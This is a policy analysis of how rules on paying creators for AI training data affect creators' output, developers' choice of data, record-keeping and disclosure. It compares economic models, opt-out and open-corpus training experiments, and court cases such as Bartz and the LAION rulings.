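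The cost of new works is even less certain. Peukert starts with a cost of $1.14 per song in 2011, which he adjusts for inflation to $1.64. Recording a song costs more than that, so the figure can only set a scale. In the simulation, new works add about $22 billion to welfare and cost $2.2 billion to make. If they cost ten times as much, the gain would disappear and the free exception would do better than the statutory licence.

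The model also leaves out the people who read books. In the model, new works are valuable only as training data, and creators' lost sales do not count as a loss. Including readers would strengthen the case for funding new works, though it would not necessarily favour a statutory licence over other ways of funding them.

### How creators have responded so far

The $22 billion depends on an estimate that creators produce 21 per cent less when developers train on their work without paying. The estimate comes from a study of Unsplash, a website where photographers mostly share pictures for free. Unsplash released some of these pictures for commercial AI research. Peukert and four co-authors compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with those whose pictures were not. After image generators became widely available in August 2022, photographers in the release uploaded about 21 per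 cent less than they otherwise would have. New pictures also became less novel and less varied.

Peukert summarises three other studies of stock-photo platforms. Lin found that production fell by 21 per cent on a platform that used its contributors' material for training, but stayed stable on a comparison platform. Huang, Fu and Ghose found that contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI and rose on a competitor that banned it. Goldberg and Lam found that uploads of pictures made without AI fell by about 20 per cent after a platform began accepting AI-generated ones.

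The similar percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the studies measure different things. The photographers in Goldberg and Lam's study faced new competition from AI pictures on the same site, which could have reduced their uploads even if no developer had trained on their work. Huang and colleagues' result may partly reflect photographers moving to the competing platform. If so, those photographers still took the pictures, and society lost less than the first platform did.

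The Unsplash study comes closest to isolating the effect of training, because both groups of photographers faced the same competition from image generators. But it cannot show why the first group uploaded less. Some may have expected to lose work, while others may have been angry that nobody asked them. A royalty might win back photographers who feared losing work but do little for those who were angry, who may care more about consent. None of the four studies can separate these motives or show whether payment would bring the uploads back.

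Peukert reviews older evidence that shows the effect of payment on creative work more clearly. Artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. When Napoleon's conquests brought French copyright law to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. But longer copyright terms for existing works raised prices and produced little or no new work. This supports Peukert's view that payment should encourage future works. He suggests that a statutory licence could apply only to those.

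Payment may not help where people have stopped contributing because they now use AI instead. Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after ChatGPT appeared. Many people now take their questions to the chatbot, and paying for answers would not bring them back to the site.

The evidence on news is mixed. Peukert cites an early study in which overall traffic to American news sites stayed stable after Google introduced AI Overviews, its summaries above search results. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent field experiment in which these summaries drew readers away from publishers.

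### Dai and colleagues: a single powerful buyer

Dai and colleagues assume that creators have full rights over their work and that bargaining costs nothing. Creators still invest too little, because they sell to only one developer. The developer offers each creator a price per unit of effort, the creators decide how much effort to make, and the developer combines their works to answer users' questions. Each creator's work has three parts:

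work = best answer + her own error + β × an error she shares with others

More effort reduces a creator's own error. The shared error could be a fashion or a common prejudice, and β measures how closely she follows it. An original creator has a β near zero.

Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort adds $100 to the value of the AI system. Her first unit costs $5, and each extra unit costs $10 more than the one before, so five units cost $125 in total and ten cost $500. The tenth costs $95 and an eleventh would cost $105, so ten units would be best for society. But to get one more unit, the developer has to raise the price it pays for every unit by $10. It maximises its profit by offering $50 and buying five units.

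Followers' effort comes closer to the ideal than original creators' effort does. When thousands of people have written similar articles, one more adds little, so even a planner who cared only about society's welfare would want little effort from each of them. If the developer buys less from followers, the value of what they still produce rises quickly, which limits how much the developer wants to cut its purchases. With a very large number of identical followers, effort settles at about 79 per cent of the ideal, compared with 50 per cent for original creators. Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". It does not mean that original creators receive a lower price per unit.

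In a version of the model that runs over time, followers also rely more on AI as it improves, and their work becomes more alike. If the developer pays everyone the same price and considers only immediate profit, the price may fall too low to keep original creators in the market. Without them, the quality of the AI system reaches a ceiling, however much similar material the developer buys. The developer could avoid this if it could recognise original work and pay more for it.

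Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together. In the example, at $100 a unit, the original creator would supply the ideal ten units, but the developer would have no reason to take part because it would pay $1,000 for work worth $1,000. The intermediary therefore combines the price per unit with a fixed payment. With equal bargaining power and no running costs, the original creator would receive $100 a unit and give back a fixed $250.

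| | Developer sets the price | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Units of effort | 5 | 10 |
| Developer pays | $250 | $750 |
| Developer's profit | $250 | $250 |
| Creator's income after the cost of effort | $125 | $250 |

The scheme works because the intermediary knows how original each creator is, what her effort costs and what she could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues admit that a real intermediary is unlikely to know all this, and they present the scheme as a benchmark. A collecting society that paid more for originality would have to judge it, and every novelist would have a reason to claim that her work is highly original.

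The assumption of one buyer is also less realistic for books than for services. A novelist can license the same book to several developers, so a low offer from one does not stop her from selling to the others. In the model, the developer also announces its price before creators start work, which is closer to commissioning new work than to licensing a finished novel. Free use reduces creators' effort to zero because the model assumes they earn nothing from readers, but a novelist whose book still sells would keep writing.

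### Luo and colleagues: paid for data, but no customers

Some companies sell creators' work alongside AI trained on it. Shutterstock's customers, for example, can buy a photographer's picture or have AI generate one. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform of this kind with two creators, one better than the other. The platform decides whether to pay them for training and sets one price for their pictures and another for AI pictures. The creators then decide whether to stay, and customers choose what to buy. A creator stays only if:

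her share of her own sales + any share of AI sales ≥ her cost of taking part

If a creator leaves, the platform loses her training data and its AI gets worse. The table applies Luo and colleagues' equations to 1,000 customers, using the values from their illustration and counting one unit of value as $100. Creators receive 30 per cent of the revenue from their own pictures. When the platform also pays for training, the creators split 30 per cent of AI revenue equally.

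| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, payment for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Better creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |

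If the platform doesn't pay creators for training, it has to keep their pictures cheap enough for the weaker creator to cover her costs of $516. If it does pay her for training, she will stay even if nobody buys her pictures, so the platform can raise their price and steer customers towards AI. She then earns almost fifteen times as much as before, all of it from supplying training data.

Both creators gain from the payments, and total welfare rises by about 5 per cent. Customers lose nearly all their benefit, because the platform charges more for creators' pictures and sets the AI price at the most customers will pay. The platform's own profit falls from about $42,900 to $38,900, so in this example it would pay creators only if the law required it. If creators had higher costs, keeping them through sales would be more expensive, and the platform might choose to pay.

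The result depends on a creator being able to take her data with her when she leaves the platform. If the platform could train on her data once and keep the benefit after she left, it would have little reason to protect her sales even without payment. The result also requires the platform to control the price of human work. Shutterstock and Adobe Stock may have that power, but the developer of a general chatbot does not set the price of novels.

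How the platform divides the money can also affect the result. If it pays creators according to how much their work improves the AI, those who contribute little may not earn enough to stay. If customers have to work hard to get the picture they want from the AI, the weaker creator may keep some of her sales.

Luo and colleagues treat the quality of each creator's work as fixed, so their model cannot show whether a photographer with no customers would keep improving. She might have good reason to produce whatever the AI needs, but she would no longer learn from customers what they like.

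### Why the models disagree

| Model | How the parties agree a price | What creators earn apart from payment for training | What does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gans | They cannot bargain before training | Sales to readers | Compensation for harm |
| Yang and Zhang | The law sets the payment | Sales to consumers | Free use if old data are plentiful; often payment if they are scarce |
| Peukert | The law sets a royalty, or owners and developers bargain | Not counted | A statutory licence |
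| Dai and colleagues | A single developer sets it | Nothing | An intermediary with full information |
| Luo and colleagues | The platform sets it | Sales through the platform | Payment raises total welfare but hurts customers |

The models disagree most sharply about licensing markets. In Peukert's simulation, creators receive far more than it costs to produce the works AI needs, whereas in Dai and colleagues' model they receive too little because the developer is the only buyer.

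Actual payments are closer to the second picture. Peukert counts deals worth at least $300 million by September 2025, while creators in his simulated market earn $32.2 billion a year after costs. This gap is a reason to doubt that replacing today's market with a statutory licence would save users from excessive royalties. It does not prove that developers have too much buying power, because they also pay less when they expect courts to let them train for free.

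The models also differ on which works should be paid more. Peukert treats new works as interchangeable, so it does not matter who makes them as long as there are enough. If Dai and colleagues are right, a statutory licence that paid the same for every work would encourage too many similar works and too few original ones. It would still be far easier to run than a system that measured originality.

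The models predict less about developers' investment than about creators'. Only Gans's model and Yang and Zhang's model let the developer decide how much to improve its AI system. Peukert takes technical progress as given, but expects his ranking to hold unless royalties discourage innovation very strongly. A royalty of half of revenue might discourage it that strongly at a start-up that has not yet made a profit.

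Most of the important inputs are still guesses. Gans does not estimate how much training material lowers costs or how often AI replaces an original work, and Dai and colleagues have no measurements of originality. Peukert's estimate of administrative costs has a better basis, an average of 10.1 per cent at 19 European collecting societies. But those 19, out of 163, were mostly large organisations in western Europe, and none of them has to divide money among millions of bloggers.

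Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Developers could remove one kind of material at a time, retrain, and report how much worse their AI systems performed. Peukert suggests that regulators require or encourage such disclosures, and that researchers study what creators do when a platform such as Spotify changes how it pays them. A photo platform could pay a randomly chosen half of its contributors for the use of their photos in training, then compare what the two halves upload. That would directly test whether payment leads contributors to produce new work, which none of the stock-photo studies could do.

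## What developers train on, and who can afford to, under each rule

Several research teams have removed one kind of material from a training corpus and measured how much worse the model became. Their results bear on the choice of legal rule because a developer that is barred from using a novel, or has to pay for it, can usually train on something else. It can license other works, scrape the web, or use works that anyone may copy because the copyright has expired or the owner chose an open licence. A company with its own platform can train on what its users upload, and any developer can have an existing model generate new text.

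If use is free, developers scrape whatever they can reach and pay only for what they can't, such as a newspaper's locked archive. Uncertainty about whether use is free can discourage them from buying licences at all. The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025) quotes internal messages in which Meta staff called one book licensing deal "unreasonably expensive" and complained that sellers took more than four weeks to deliver. A director of engineering added that licensing even one book would weaken the company's fair use defence.

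An opt-in rule makes every substitute for scraping more attractive. It particularly favours large platforms, which can put consent to training in the terms their users accept, while a start-up has no users to ask. An opt-out rule leaves most scraped material available. A price per work leads developers to drop works worth less to them than the price.

If developers instead pay a share of their revenue, using one more book adds nothing to what they owe. But if the charge applies only to models trained on copyrighted works, as in India's proposal, a developer that uses a single copyrighted novel owes the full percentage. If it would lose less than that by training only on out-of-copyright text, it will do so, and no creator will be paid. The law would also have to specify whether openly licensed works trigger the charge, since they are still under copyright.

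### Training without the sites that object

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how opt-outs affect a model's performance. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the collection by 8 per cent, measured in tokens (words and word fragments). They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Each had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

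The model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8 per cent on ten standard tests, and the one trained with them averaged 42.5. Also removing 1,158 news sites cut the collection by about another 4 per cent and gave an average of 42.6.

These figures don't prove that excluding data doesn't harm performance. The reduced model was ahead overall because of a single test, and on the other nine it was about 0.3 points behind. On one test with five possible answers, both models scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing. Because models this small lack some abilities, comparing them can't show whether excluding data would weaken those abilities.

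The reduced model also did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead it. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites and trained it on 100 billion more. It scored 63.0 per cent on questions about biomedical research when the extra text included blocked medical sites, and 61.4 per cent when it did not. A version with much less training showed no such difference, so excluding sites may reduce performance more as training increases.

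The Swiss universities behind this study later trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 15 trillion tokens filtered in a similar way. Apertus shows that developers can respect opt-outs at that scale. But no one trained the same model on unfiltered text for comparison, so nobody can tell how much better Apertus would have been without the filter.

Opt-outs cause only small losses partly because they don't work very well, which should worry owners. Copies of their articles on other sites stay in the corpus. In the full collection, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens with a New York Times page. Removing the blocked sites reduced this only to 0.267 per cent, and many of the remaining matches were republished text. A rule that kept out every copy of a work might cause larger losses.

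### Training only on open text

An opt-in rule would exclude far more. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the extreme case, in which no owner sells a licence. They collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and out-of-copyright text from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, government documents, code and transcribed videos. They used it to train two models with seven billion weights each.

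The first model was trained on one trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size, trained with the same amount of compute, on more than half of the tests, although those models were trained on unlicensed text. The second was trained on two trillion tokens and was about as good as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Both were strong on academic knowledge and programming. The first was weaker on some tests of everyday common sense, probably because personal blogs, where people discuss hobbies and sport, rarely have an open licence.

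The bigger problem is the amount of open text, since Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. The Chinese model Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size as theirs but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests, though newer training methods may explain part of its lead. In 2025, open text was enough to match models from about two years earlier, but the experiment does not establish whether it would be enough for the best models of 2026. Under an opt-in rule, developers could also buy licences, so they would have more text than Kandpal and colleagues did.

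### What a model knows about one book

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested commercial models on passages from 12,916 books, 6,349 of which were in Books3. They removed a character's name from each passage and asked the models to supply it, such as "Grover" in a few lines from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*.

Books in Books3 might be better known than others, in which case models could learn about them elsewhere. To allow for this, Jia and Nagaraj used year of publication, which strongly affected a book's chance of being in the collection. They estimated that inclusion raised accuracy by 21 to 23 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models and by 7 to 9 per cent for Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model. It had no detectable effect on a small Llama model. The effect was larger for less popular books, which other websites discuss less.

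In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag calls the result an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The objection to the definition is convincing, because a model that can name a minor character is not necessarily better at writing fiction. But the result fits another finding by Fan and colleagues, whose model trained without the blocked sites answered 27.5 per cent of questions about New York Times articles correctly, compared with 28.9 per cent for the model trained on everything. In both studies, leaving out a work seems mainly to reduce the model's knowledge of that work.

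Jia and Nagaraj conclude that owners of unusual material should have more bargaining power. This makes more sense for a specialist medical journal than for an obscure novel, because a developer gains little from knowledge that few of its customers will ask for.

### Who opts out

Excluding works can also bias a corpus. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion images with captions. Fewer than 0.01 per cent of the images (about 500,000) were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. Keeping only images with suitable licence information made the dataset far smaller and severely biased, while an opt-out system distorted it less.

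Few rightsholders had expressed any preference. According to Peukert, this research found that about 7 in 10,000 had opted in and 2 in 100 had opted out. Stock-photo websites used the opt-out most, so the images removed differed systematically from those that remained. A model might therefore train on proportionally fewer staged photographs of business meetings and more holiday photos.

Owners who don't opt out haven't necessarily agreed to training. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* reports that when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with the developer Stability AI, only 10 per cent did. The essay contrasts such low figures with what creators say they want. Websites tend to block either no AI crawlers or many. Of 509 that the media standards body IPTC checked for *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, about half blocked none and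 a quarter blocked more than 20.

Peukert treats the bias as an argument for a statutory licence, since an owner who withdraws a work doesn't consider the harm to everyone else. But if a few stock agencies own most of the missing pictures, a developer can buy access to them through a few contracts. The argument is stronger for languages such as Slovenian and Polish, which have much less text online. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) reports that developers say opt-outs do disproportionate damage in these languages.

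### How works lose their labels

An owner's objection or licence terms often fail to reach the developer when one organisation collects data and another trains on it. The Hamburg case that LAION won is an example. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) reproduces the court's reasoning that building a dataset to give away is non-commercial, whatever use companies later make of it. In December 2025, an appeals court also ruled against Robert Kneschke, the photographer who had sued, and held that his opt-out was invalid because it was not machine-readable, according to *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules* (Westphal and Preiss, 2025).

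A company that trains on such a dataset cannot rely on the non-profit's research exception and needs Article 4 instead. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the appeals court thought Article 4 covers generative AI. Under Article 4, the company has to respect valid opt-outs. But a photographer may have added an opt-out to a website after the non-profit's crawler visited, and the dataset may not record it. In *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION*, Spawning, which makes opt-out tools, argues that developers should check for objections both when they collect data and when they train.

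Two publicly funded projects that Drabczyk and Tarkowski studied have been more cautious than LAION. The research institutions behind the Polish model PLLUM could have used the research exception, but they relied on Article 4 because businesses would be free to use the finished model. The German project SOOFI switched to Article 4 for a similar reason. If the projects' reading of the law is right, a non-profit that releases a dataset has more freedom than one that releases a model trained on it. This rewards splitting the work between two organisations, and objections get lost when the work is split that way.

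Licence labels can be wrong from the start. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence without the right to grant it. A related mistake is to confuse the licence on a collection with the licences on its contents. FineWeb's open licence, for example, covers only the collection, and each page still belongs to whoever wrote it.

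Careful developers can disagree about whether to use a source. Kandpal and colleagues left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, because they didn't trust its licence information. The builders of the Dutch model GPT-NL included it as an established open collection. Kandpal and colleagues used Wikipedia, but the GPT-NL builders left it out because its licence might require them to release their model on the same terms.

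Machine-generated text is even harder to trace. The European project OpenEuroLLM needed another 100 billion words in each of many smaller languages, and obtained them by machine-translating a dataset of English web pages. If one of those pages contains a chapter of a novel, a search for the author's words will not find the Slovenian version. That version can be traced to the author only if the developer recorded which page it translated.

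When a model writes exercises or stories from scratch, there may be no source page to record, since the text draws on everything the model was trained on. Rasin (2025) points out that such data will keep using works whose owners have opted out unless the developer generates a new set after every opt-out. Kandpal and colleagues excluded text generated by models trained on unlicensed works because it is unsettled whether anyone can openly license it.

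### Which rules reward broken records

A developer has more to gain from losing track of a work's origin under some rules than under others.

| Rule | What the developer gains |
|---|---|
| The owner must consent | It avoids her refusal, her fee and perhaps damages |
| The owner may opt out | It can use a copy that has lost the objection |
| A price for each work used | It avoids the price of that work |
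| A share of revenue from models trained on copyrighted works | It avoids the whole bill if nobody can trace any such work |
| A share of all AI revenue | Nothing |
| Free use | Nothing |

Suppose it costs $20 to train on a book and $1 to have a model rewrite it. A developer that trains on the rewrite instead saves $19 if the law treats the rewrite as a new work. If the law treats it as an adaptation, the developer still saves the $19 as long as nobody notices. A developer can also buy the rewrite from a supplier and truthfully state that it has never copied the book.

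A legislature could close this gap by treating a model trained on machine-generated text as if it had also been trained on the works used to train the text's generator. But most text generators were trained on copyrighted works, so almost every developer that uses machine-generated text would then have to pay. A charge on models trained on copyrighted works would then come close to a charge on all AI revenue.

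Under that broader charge, developers have no reason to hide where a work came from, but they also have no incentive to keep the records a collecting society needs to divide the money.

### Fixed costs and small developers

The cost of complying with a rule can determine who builds models. If a developer needed 1,000 licences and each contract cost $6,000 to negotiate, it would spend $6 million before paying owners any fees. The table compares this cost with a 2 per cent share of revenue.

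| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost of negotiating 1,000 contracts | 2 per cent of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $6 million, or 0.06 per cent of revenue | $200 million |
| $1 million | $6 million, or six times its revenue | $20,000 |
| None, because it gives its model away | $6 million | Nothing |

The large company would much prefer to negotiate contracts, while the small ones would much prefer the revenue share. Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviews covering seven European projects show how high the fixed costs can be. PLLUM needed a dedicated team to sign licences for a small part of its corpus. The Slovenian project GAMS spent two years reaching an agreement with the national library. OpenEuroLLM had no budget for licences or its own crawling, so it relied on web data collected by others, whose records had gaps.

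Opt-outs also have fixed costs, because owners express them in many ways. One project found that searching its text for written objections would use a significant part of the computing budget for the whole model. Legal uncertainty can also make several projects pay for the same work. The European project HPLT spent €6 million turning raw web data into 50 terabytes of clean text in 200 languages, but it is unclear whether other researchers may have a copy.

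Some owners want to help small public projects. Several Slovenian publishers gave GAMS access to their texts, and the country's press agency did so in return for technical support. A start-up that competes with Google is less likely to receive such offers.

A revenue share creates a different problem for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, so their developers may earn nothing while other companies make money from their work. The GPT-NL project promised its publishers a share of revenue based on how much data each supplied and how much of it the developers used. To have revenue to share, the project charges businesses for the model and offers a free licence only to researchers. This gives publishers a reason to contribute good material, but the model is not open.

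Peukert suggests exempting non-commercial research and putting a levy on products that companies later build from it. Free models could then survive, and the companies that profit from them would pay. But whoever collects the levy has to discover that a product began as a research model, and its maker may have trained that model further and renamed it, or used only its output to train another one.

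Rules that drive out small developers also make royalties more harmful, because in Peukert's model a royalty reduces social welfare more when developers have more market power. Established companies that trained while the law was lax can keep their models and use them to generate text, even if a later consent rule makes it much harder for newcomers to obtain the same works.

### Training abroad

Developers who dislike a country's rule may also train somewhere else. In *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, a Center for Data Innovation paper, Castro (2026) warns that strict rules will push AI development towards more permissive countries. Peukert cites studies in which countries with exceptions for text and data mining had about 0.5 per cent faster growth in research output, patents and new companies, but he adds that other differences between the countries are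 hard to rule out as the cause.

Moving training to another country can work as a legal strategy because copyright law generally applies where the copying happens. In 2025, Getty Images dropped the training claim from its London lawsuit against Stability AI because it could not show that the company had trained its model in Britain.

A country can respond by attaching duties to the sale of a model instead of to its training. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to have a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs under Article 4. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the consultation document that Open Future (2026) answered. A recital in the Act's preamble extends it to models trained anywhere in the world, but recitals guide courts and do not bind them.

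Whether a developer obeys such a condition depends on whether obeying costs more than the profit it would lose by leaving. Suppose a developer earns €2 billion a year in Europe, of which €400 million is profit. It would not leave to avoid a €30 million levy, or to avoid honouring opt-outs if they weaken its model as little as Fan and colleagues found. A full opt-in rule might cost it more than €400 million by making its model worse than its rivals' everywhere. It could then leave Europe or build a separate European model. Developers would be quicker to leave a small country that acted alone, because they would have less revenue to lose there.

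If the developer sells one model worldwide, a European novelist's opt-out also keeps her book out of the model that Americans use. But a condition on selling in Europe does not entirely remove the incentive to train elsewhere, because a developer that trains in Europe has to meet the same condition and can also be sued there for copying.

This approach is hardest to apply to open weights. A developer with no customers or offices in Europe can post a model online, and Europeans can download it without a sale that a regulator could block. A regulator could still act against a European company that builds a product on those weights, but that company may be unable to find out what the original developer trained on.

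## Whether developers keep and disclose records of their data

A company that builds on someone else's model can learn what data went into it only if the original developer kept a record and is willing to show it. A developer can keep a complete list of its sources without showing it to anyone, let an auditor read it under a confidentiality agreement, or post it online, where novelists can search for their own books.

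Developers have technical reasons to keep records of their training data, such as tracing planted text and finding test questions that leaked into the corpus. They can get these benefits without disclosing the records.

### What a record can cost

A record of training data can become evidence in court. The following condition is a simple illustration with invented figures. A developer keeps a record if

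benefit of the record − cost of keeping it > rise in expected liability that it causes

Suppose a developer trained on 500,000 works without a licence and would owe $3,000 for each, about the price per book in the Bartz settlement, or $1.5 billion in total, if the owners could prove it. Suppose also that the owners have a 20 per cent chance of winning without records and a 60 per cent chance with them. Keeping records then raises the developer's expected liability from $300 million to $900 million, and being able to trace planted text is unlikely to be worth the extra $600 million.

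Publishing the records costs developers more, because owners can also learn from them that they have a reason to sue. The table splits the owners' chance of winning into two parts.

| | Chance that owners sue | Chance that they win if they sue | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 80% | 25% | $300 million |
| Private records | 80% | 75% | $900 million |
| Published records | 100% | 90% | $1,350 million |

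A developer stays in the second row if its auditor must keep the contents of the records secret, but is close to the third if the auditor must tell owners what she finds.

The cost of records rises in proportion to the penalty, so at $30,000 a work the same records would cost $6 billion. This is a problem for property rules, because a penalty large enough to protect an owner's refusal also gives developers a strong reason not to keep the evidence she needs.

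Poor records also weaken the penalty. If they reduce the owners' chance of winning from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the average cost of a $3,000 penalty falls from $600 to $60 a work, and a developer that would have paid $500 for a licence will copy the work without one.

Under American law, a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant files. If it deletes electronic files to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. But these sanctions do not apply to a company that never recorded where its files came from.

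### The same test under other rules

The next table applies the condition to five situations, each with 500,000 works.

| Situation | Expected payment without records | Expected payment with records |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed works, $3,000 each | $300 million | $900 million |
| Licensed works, if owners sue anyway | $150 million | $15 million |
| Royalty of $20 per work | $6.4 million | $10 million |
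| Levy of 2 per cent on revenue of $1 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| Damages for lost profits | $30 million | $90 million |

A developer with a licensed corpus needs its records to defend itself against claims. In the second row, the assumed chance of losing a $1.5 billion claim is 10 per cent for a developer that cannot find its contracts and 1 per cent for one with good files. Keeping the records therefore reduces the expected loss by $135 million, so the developer will keep them even if no law requires it to.

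Most developers have a mixture of licensed and unlicensed works. If 450,000 works are licensed and 50,000 are not, keeping records of the licensed works saves the developer $121.5 million, while keeping records of the unlicensed works costs it $60 million. The developer therefore does best by keeping excellent records of the licensed works and none of the unlicensed ones. An auditor who doesn't ask what else is in the corpus will then see impressive contracts and may not learn about the unlicensed works.

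Under a royalty per work, the developer owes $10 million but could report only 200,000 works and pay $4 million. Suppose that a developer caught by an audit must pay the missing $6 million and a penalty of the same size. Without records, an audit has a 20 per cent chance of catching the developer, so under-reporting saves $6 million and costs an average of $2.4 million in later payments. With records, the chance is 60 per cent and the average cost is $7.2 million, so reporting honestly is cheaper. A collecting society could get the same result without better records by raising the penalty to at least four times the missing royalties.

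Under a flat levy, a developer owes the same amount whatever its records contain, so it keeps them if they are useful enough to justify the cost of storage and staff. It may still refuse to publish them, because rivals could copy its choice of sources.

The last row supposes that 25,000 of the owners lost $6,000 each and have to prove that the developer used their works. Records hurt the developer a tenth as much as in the first row, because most owners have no claim. Records can also help the developer defeat false claims by showing that a claimant's thriller was never in the corpus.

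American developers currently face a version of the mixed case. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a receipt for a second-hand book supports a developer's defence, while a log of downloads from a pirate library supports a claim against it. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to keep their receipts but not their download logs.

### What developers disclose

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, says that companies have become less willing to share information about their data because of legal uncertainty over how they collect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists protecting intellectual property, staying ahead of competitors and improving security as companies' legitimate reasons for secrecy about training data. It adds that secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data.

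Fear of lawsuits and fear of competitors both lead companies to say little about their data, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive is at work. The best figures on disclosure come from an annual index that scores companies on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. On average, they earned 31 per cent of the points for disclosing how they acquired data and 15 per cent of the points for disclosing what the data contained.

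| Company | How it acquired its data | What the data contained |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Mistral, Midjourney and xAI | 0% | 0% |

Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing training data. That seems to be only part of the explanation. In their scores, companies earned just 26 per cent of the points for disclosing computing power, although saying how many chips they used would not help a copyright holder sue them. Competition is a more likely reason for that secrecy, and it probably explains some of the secrecy about data too.

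IBM's perfect score also shows that a company can disclose a great deal despite the legal risk. IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon all sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that these four earned, on average, about five times as many points as the other companies for disclosing the resources behind their models. A bank that builds a model into its products wants to know that the model won't expose it to a lawsuit, so records may help these developers win customers. But companies whose data carries little legal risk also have the least to lose from disclosure, and the index cannot separate the two effects.

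The average total score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, with data among the weakest areas every year. The index became stricter in 2025 and kept only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged, which may explain much of the fall. The companies' cooperation is easier to compare across years. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies that the index team contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30 per cent did. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said that it was too busy, and another that it did not consider itself an AI developer.

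Developers also publish the data itself less often than they used to, which *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a paper on fully open language models, attributes to legal uncertainty. Some now publish most of their data and keep the rest private, much like the selective records in the mixed case, so that they can train on material they could not release.

Few creators can find out whether developers have trained on their work. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British government survey in which 22 per cent of artists said developers had and 63 per cent were unsure. British law does not require developers to publish information about the copyright works they used.

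Developers who keep their training data secret to defend against creators' claims also keep information from safety researchers. Researchers have prevented models from learning about biological threats by filtering the training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and outsiders need information about the data to judge how it affects a model's safety. Developers have little reason to consider the public benefit of such assessments when they decide what to disclose.

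### Records in court

The Bartz case shows why a lawyer might advise a developer to keep less data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an analysis of a bill on training data, recounts the court's findings about Anthropic's library. Employees said the company would keep its copies, including pirated ones, "forever" for "general purpose", even after deciding never to train on them. This hurt Anthropic's fair use defence because the company could not justify keeping those copies as a step in training.

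Deleting the files would not have made the downloads lawful. Judge Alsup thought that pirating a book available for purchase infringes copyright even if the developer uses the copy for training and immediately discards it. But without the files and the records of how Anthropic got them, the authors would have found it much harder to prove what the company had copied.

In 2022, before any author had sued it, OpenAI deleted two book datasets known as Books1 and Books2. The authors who later sued say that the books came from Library Genesis. OpenAI said that it deleted the datasets because it no longer used them, and the two sides have fought over whether the authors may read its internal messages about the decision. The timing alone does not show whether OpenAI was getting rid of evidence or clearing out old files.

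Courts can also order a developer to show its data to the other side without publishing it. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on machines OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, the lawyers said that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results, but that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. An owner may therefore depend on the developer's staff and equipment even with a court's help.

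People disagree about how much this secrecy keeps owners out of court. In a letter opposing the California bill, the digital rights group EFF (2026) pointed to more than 100 American copyright lawsuits against AI companies. It added that courts have sometimes made assumptions against developers when it was unclear which works they had used. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied, in effect, that many artists cannot afford a lawsuit, and that suing is their only way to find out whether a developer used a specific work.

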